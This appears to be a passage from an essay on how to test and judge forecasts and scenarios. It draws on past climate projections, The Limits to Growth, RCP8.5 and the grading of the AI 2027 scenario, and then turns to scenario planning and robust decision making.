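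The proposed remedy has two parts. In the first, the schools design a study together and state in advance what they expect it to find and how much each result would change their views. For example, the sceptics might predict that expertise makes no difference beyond five years, with an effect size of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. (The effect size is the specialists' average advantage divided by how much that advantage varies between questions.) The Meliorists might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measured advantage on nuclear weapons, over all three time ranges, was 0.4.

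If both bets were bell curves and the 0.4 were exact, it would favour the Meliorists by about 800 to 1. With a standard error of 0.1, the odds fall to about 23 to 1, and with 0.2, to about 3 to 1. The larger error seems more realistic because the result depended on three countries. But Tetlock and colleagues wrote these bets as illustrations when they already knew the result, so neither side has lost a bet. The bets are useful for showing how large a new study would have to be before either side should concede.

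The second part is a "Lakatosian scorecard", which outside reviewers use to grade how each school responds to the results. They grade "Threat Deflection", or how hard the school works to dismiss unwelcome findings, and "Generativity", or whether its replies lead to new, testable hypotheses. A school fails if it goes back on a bet without offering a testable reason. Meliorists who blame poor working conditions would do reasonably well if they also predicted how much more accurate rested and trained forecasters would be. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a reply is a fruitful idea or an unfocused search for supporting evidence, but extreme cases should be easy to recognize.

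The scorecard in effect grades fruitfulness, and it could work for forecasts of AI. Someone whose forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low might reply that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI systems are at work. This reply would be degenerating if they made no further prediction, but progressive if they went on to correctly predict how far the output of firms using AI would lag behind the scores.

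A good record of short-term forecasts would be a reason to take a school of thought's next prediction seriously, but not to assume that it will come true. Le Verrier used Newtonian theory to predict Neptune's position correctly, but later used the same theory to predict a planet between Mercury and the Sun that does not exist.

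## Whether scenarios can be tested, and what makes them fruitful

A claim that something could happen is hard to prove wrong, because it can be true even if the thing never happens. But most scenarios also contain bolder claims about causes. Suppose a writer predicts that AI companies will build up a certain amount of computing power and then use it to automate their own research. If they reach that amount and people still do the research, the writer was wrong about what that much computing power can do, even if the scenario included no dates.

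Climate scientists have faced this problem since 1970. They want to test their models of the atmosphere, but the temperature in thirty years also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which such models can't predict.

### Scoring a model on the inputs that occurred

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how temperature responds to them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared each projected warming trend with the trend observed after publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

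They then compared the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing due to people, and $F_{2\times}$ is 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each warming figure is divided by its own forcing, so a wrong guess about emissions mostly drops out. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

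The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. His middle scenario, B, which he thought perhaps the most plausible of three, gave about 54% too much warming. But it assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the data.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than predicting no change scores 0.

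| Projection | Skill on temperature over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

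The average is the same with and without the adjustment because the adjustment lowered some scores as much as it raised others. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made their models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two mistakes cancelled, as Cotra's errors about hardware and spending did, and the temperature forecasts were nearly right.

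A forecaster could abuse this method by blaming every miss on the inputs. Hausfather and colleagues guarded against that by applying the same formula to every projection, even when it made a projection look worse. The formula is less suited to Hansen's scenario C, in which forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, so the ratio of warming to forcing no longer measures the model's physics properly. The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from an earlier paper of his.

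To grade an AI scenario in this way, a critic would need a record of the inputs: the computing power, money and researchers that companies actually used, and any laws that slowed them down. The scenario's writer would have to publish in advance a rule for predicting capabilities from those inputs, so that the critic could rerun it with the true figures. The critic would also need a measure of capability that still works at the end of the period the scenario covers, and METR's time horizons are already unreliable above 16 hours. Even then, we would learn less than we do from the same test of a climate forecast, because a new training method can change what a given amount of computing power achieves, while the physics that connected forcing to warming in 1970 still holds.

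### The runs of *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an association of business leaders, scientists and officials. They used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources up to 2100. In their "standard run", growth continued into the twenty-first century until resources ran short, and then industrial output and population collapsed. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, new technology or deliberate limits on growth softened the decline or prevented it. The book did not predict collapse by 2000, though critics often say it did.

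In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He found that the standard run fitted well, while the run with extensive new technology and the run with deliberate limits fitted badly. In 2021 Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and four runs. The two that fitted best were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the run with extensive new technology, which ends in a milder decline, and both fitted better than the standard run.

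The ranking could change so easily because the runs had barely diverged. Herrington notes that the differences in fit were often small and that the four runs diverge much more after 2020. Suppose one run puts an index of industrial output at 150 in 2020, another puts it at 155, and the typical error in the data is 10. Even a measured value of exactly 150 would favour the first run by only about 1.1 to 1. The standard run also showed steady growth until about 2000, so anyone who had extended the trends of the 1960s would probably have matched much of the same data without predicting a collapse.

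The method that worked for climate models is hard to use on World3, because the model generates nearly all of its own inputs. Users must still supply a few, including the total stock of non-renewable resources, which nobody knows. A critic therefore can't easily tell whether the estimate of the stock or the model itself is wrong. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data, and the new version still showed a collapse. But they kept the structure that produces the collapse, so their result does not test that structure.

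### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Some scenarios mislead readers, who take them for forecasts. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that climate researchers adopted around 2011 as common inputs for their models. It assumes a large population and heavy use of coal, and forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the high extreme of a range of plausible scenarios. Its developers called it a baseline, meaning only that it included no policy to limit warming. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which most readers would understand as what will happen if nothing changes.

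Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020, pointing out that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and arguing that the world was heading for roughly 3°C of warming, well below what RCP8.5 implied. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 figure, a closer match than for any other pathway. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match depended on land-use emissions, which are poorly known, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling behind the pathway. Their answer seems better for 2100, since the pathway's distinctive feature is its coal use late in the century, which a match over fifteen years does little to test.

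The dispute over using RCP8.5 as a baseline is now largely settled. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low, given developments in the energy industry. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview of the pathways, has since worked with colleagues to design the scenarios for the next round of model comparisons. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than RCP8.5's successor, which they think has become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions.

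The older studies can still be useful. A physicist who used RCP8.5 to learn how the atmosphere responds to strong forcing may have learned something true, because the response does not depend on whether anyone burns the coal. But an economist who used RCP8.5 to estimate the damage people should expect by 2100 probably estimated too much.

### How AI 2027 has been graded

The AI Futures Project filled its scenario *AI 2027* with dated details, partly so that people could check them. In February 2026 it published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which estimated how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the scenario. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

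Some predictions were close, but others were far off. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted.

The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The graders preferred the lower figure because they thought what matters most is how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. The difference between computing power and the capability it yields is close to the distinction Hausfather and colleagues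 drew between forcing and response. If computing power was on schedule and capabilities were late, the scenario was probably too optimistic about the response. But the graders could not rule out that some company had secretly trained a much larger model than any they knew of.

The scenario's prediction about time horizons was unclear. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

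The speedup that AI gives to AI research got the lowest mark. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that this was arguably the most important part of the forecast and had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that it had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. For example, forecasters might believe that AI speeds up research by 20% and expect this to reach 40%, then later decide that it began at 4% and has now reached 24%. The speedup would have risen by the 20 points they predicted, but measured from their original 20% it would have risen by only 4 points, a fifth of the predicted gain. Kokotajlo's reply is fair about the rate of change, but the forecast was still wrong about the level, which the scenario's later events depend on.

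By the summer of 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace of progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as a working figure. The rise may be partly because the group dropped predictions that had already expired, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group said its biggest miss was on how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey it had chosen showed no progress, but AI seemed to its members much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They also admitted that, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had it doing by mid-2026.

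These admissions suggest that the group was trying to be honest, and it chose the harsher figure, 65% rather than 84%. Still, the people who wrote the predictions also decided what the predictions had meant, which to keep and how to average them. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* would not have let its authors make all of these decisions themselves.

Outsiders have checked the scenario too. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader found that the predictions for August 2025 had mostly come true by the end of September. The scenario was published in early April, so five months of predicted progress took about six months, a pace of about 83%. The reader noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone with no connection to the group, follows 53 predictions. By April 2026 it classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging"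 and nine as not yet testable. The 27 successes are 51% of all the predictions and 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker is not fully independent, because its author calibrates it partly against the group's own grades.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, which he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that he got it all right, then listed exceptions, such as AI beating people at the game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. Its writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*. It would be better if the writers of a scenario fixed the measures and the averaging rule on the day they published, and somebody with no stake in the answer applied them. The grader should also score a rival forecast, because knowing that *AI 2027* ran at 65% or 75% of its predicted pace does not show whether anyone else did better. In a survey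 of forecasters about AI in 2025, the respondents also expected too much of SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of the year when it was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

Accurate predictions so far would not show that the rest of the scenario is likely. One commenter at Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that the first does not imply the second. The post's author had similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something more complicated will not disagree much about events until very capable AI arrives. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, replied that useful evidence would appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation. If the critics are right, AI scenarios are now in the same position as the runs of *The Limits to Growth*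 were in 2000.

Some claims in the scenario have no measure. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* remarked that nobody can grade the statement that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the aims its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong. The group's newer forecasts are also harder to refute by date, because they are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to separate technology from politics, but if governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to fault a missed date without first working out how much delay the slowdown caused.

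### What people mean by fruitfulness

Many people who write scenarios care less about being right than about being useful. They might say that a scenario succeeds if it leads other people to do research, tells them what to watch for, or helps them make better decisions. A scenario can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. RCP8.5, for example, led to a great deal of research but probably made some planning worse.

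The philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished two kinds of fertility in *The Fertility of Theory and the Unit for Appraisal in Science* (1976). A theory has proven fertility if researchers have already used it to make successful discoveries, and untested fertility if it merely looks promising. McMullin thought proven fertility counts as evidence for a theory, while promise is a reason to work on it.

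Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom shows how proven fertility can be evidence. Bohr treated the nucleus as fixed and concluded that a certain constant for ionised helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen. The astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr answered that a real nucleus moves slightly as the electron goes round it, and that allowing for this gave 4.00163. He got the correction by making the model more realistic, and such close agreement would have been very unlikely if nothing in the model were right. Electrons do not travel in orbits as Bohr supposed, but his success supported the parts of the model that produced it, such as fixed energy levels, and later physics kept those parts.

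A scenario's promise needs a different justification. *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) argues that no line of research is worth pursuing in itself, only in relation to a goal or a possible future. It discusses a proposal that scientists should keep alternative theories alive in case the accepted ones run into a crisis. Doing so makes sense if a crisis is a serious possibility, even an unlikely one, but would waste resources if no crisis came. By the same reasoning, a scenario of sudden AI progress could justify research into how to control such systems even if the scenario were improbable. Virmajoki also cites Thomas Nickles, who observed that scientists have known some of their most fruitful theories to be false, and that some true results lead to nothing further.

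A scenario that tells people what to watch is partly a source of evidence and partly a practical tool. *AI 2027* dated the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's programmers by extending METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon such an AI would need. Its authors now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's middle guesses are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, and that full replacement corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

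METR's study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by about a year, and starting from 4 would bring it forward by about eight months. The scenario has therefore been modestly fruitful, because it shows which measurement would most reduce the disagreement. That measurement will support the scenario's mechanism only if the result is one that the mechanism implies and rival accounts do not.

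### Whether scenario exercises change minds or improve decisions

Scenarios can change what people do. In an experiment reported in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told one group of Arizona homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asked another group to imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second signed up, although imagining the benefits had given the second group no new evidence that cable television was worth the money.

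Advocates of scenario planning hope that considering several futures will make people less sure of any one of them. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. The effect is less clear for professionals. In three field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), transport planners judged long-term investments before and after working through scenarios, and on average their confidence did not change. They came to favour investments that did well in the scenario they had just considered, and those who worked with several scenarios moved towards more flexible options. An exercise that uses a single scenario may therefore just push people towards whatever suits that scenario.

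Min Gong and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more directly. They asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as a set of scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose policies that performed well across the whole range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the fishery's managers want, since managers who can tolerate a few bad years might do better on average with the policy that the forecast group preferred.

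The largest measured benefit comes from role-play. In 2005 Kesten Green published a comparison of forecasting methods based on eight real conflicts, including a standoff over water and a hostile takeover. Students who read a description and used their own judgment picked the actual outcome 32% of the time, and experts in game theory did so 31% of the time. When students acted out the roles, their role-plays reached the actual outcome 62% of the time. So role-play can provide evidence about what will happen, at least when the parties and their aims are known and the dispute is already under way. Nobody has shown that it works for a conflict in 2060 between organisations that do not exist yet.

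None of these experiments followed a long-range decision to its outcome.

### Choosing without probabilities

Robust decision making is a method for using scenarios without deciding how likely each one is. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate how a proposed plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions that the plan's failures have in common, and these conditions define the scenarios. Finally, they change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California and found that its plan did badly when lower rainfall, smaller water imports and slower groundwater refilling occurred together.

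A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If $C(s,f)$ is the cost of plan $s$ in future $f$, its regret is

$$R(s,f) = C(s,f) - \min_{s'} C(s',f)$$

The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for a government preparing for AI to replace workers.

| Plan | Slow change | Steady change | Sudden change | Largest regret |
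|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 200 | 130 |
| Build a large support system now | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Build a small system that can grow | 15 | 45 | 90 | 20 |

The small system isn't the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is by far the lowest. A government could choose it without agreeing on when or how fast change will come.

Analysts still have to judge probability when they choose which futures to include in the table. If they left out sudden change, waiting would be the best plan in every remaining column. Leaving a future out therefore has the same effect as giving it no chance, and including one requires some standard of plausibility. Analysts can reduce this problem by calculating a break-even probability, as in the earlier example of a safety rule. If the only alternative to sudden change is slow change, the small system has a lower expected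 cost than waiting when sudden change is more than 12% likely. If the alternative is steady change, the threshold is about 4%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates of the chance of hazards that could end or wreck civilisation. They argue that mapping several futures is not enough and that planners eventually need numbers, because governments and funders have to set priorities among dangers and sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. So robust decision making is most useful once somebody has decided which danger to work on.

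The method also depends on the simulation being accurate. If World3 is wrong about what causes collapse, a plan that does well in ten thousand of its runs may still fail. Before using the simulation to choose a plan, analysts can test it as Hausfather and colleagues did, by feeding in actual past inputs and comparing its response with what happened.

### False scenarios that bear fruit

One objection to using fruitfulness as a criterion is that a false scenario may be very fruitful if enough people find it exciting. It may fill conferences, attract money and inspire hundreds of papers, many of them good. Beard and colleagues found evidence that supports this worry. People who study existential risk still often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist, so wide use is a weak sign of quality in that field.

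The test for explanations applies here too. A vivid story may be just as likely to inspire a hundred papers if its mechanism isn't real, in which case the papers are no evidence for the mechanism. But if one of the papers derives a new prediction that is much more likely to come true if the mechanism is real, the prediction's success is evidence for the mechanism and its failure is evidence against it.

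Failed predictions have to count as well. A popular scenario attracts more tests than an obscure one, and if researchers run a hundred tests that each have a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, they should expect about five successes even if the proposed mechanism is false. Listing only those five would make the mechanism look well supported. A fair comparison with a less popular rival requires a record of how many predictions people drew from each scenario and what share came true.

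A scenario's usefulness in decisions depends even less on whether it is true. A city that builds a flood wall because of an exaggerated scenario may benefit from the wall when a smaller flood comes. The scenario was useful, but engineers should still not use it to estimate the height of the next flood.
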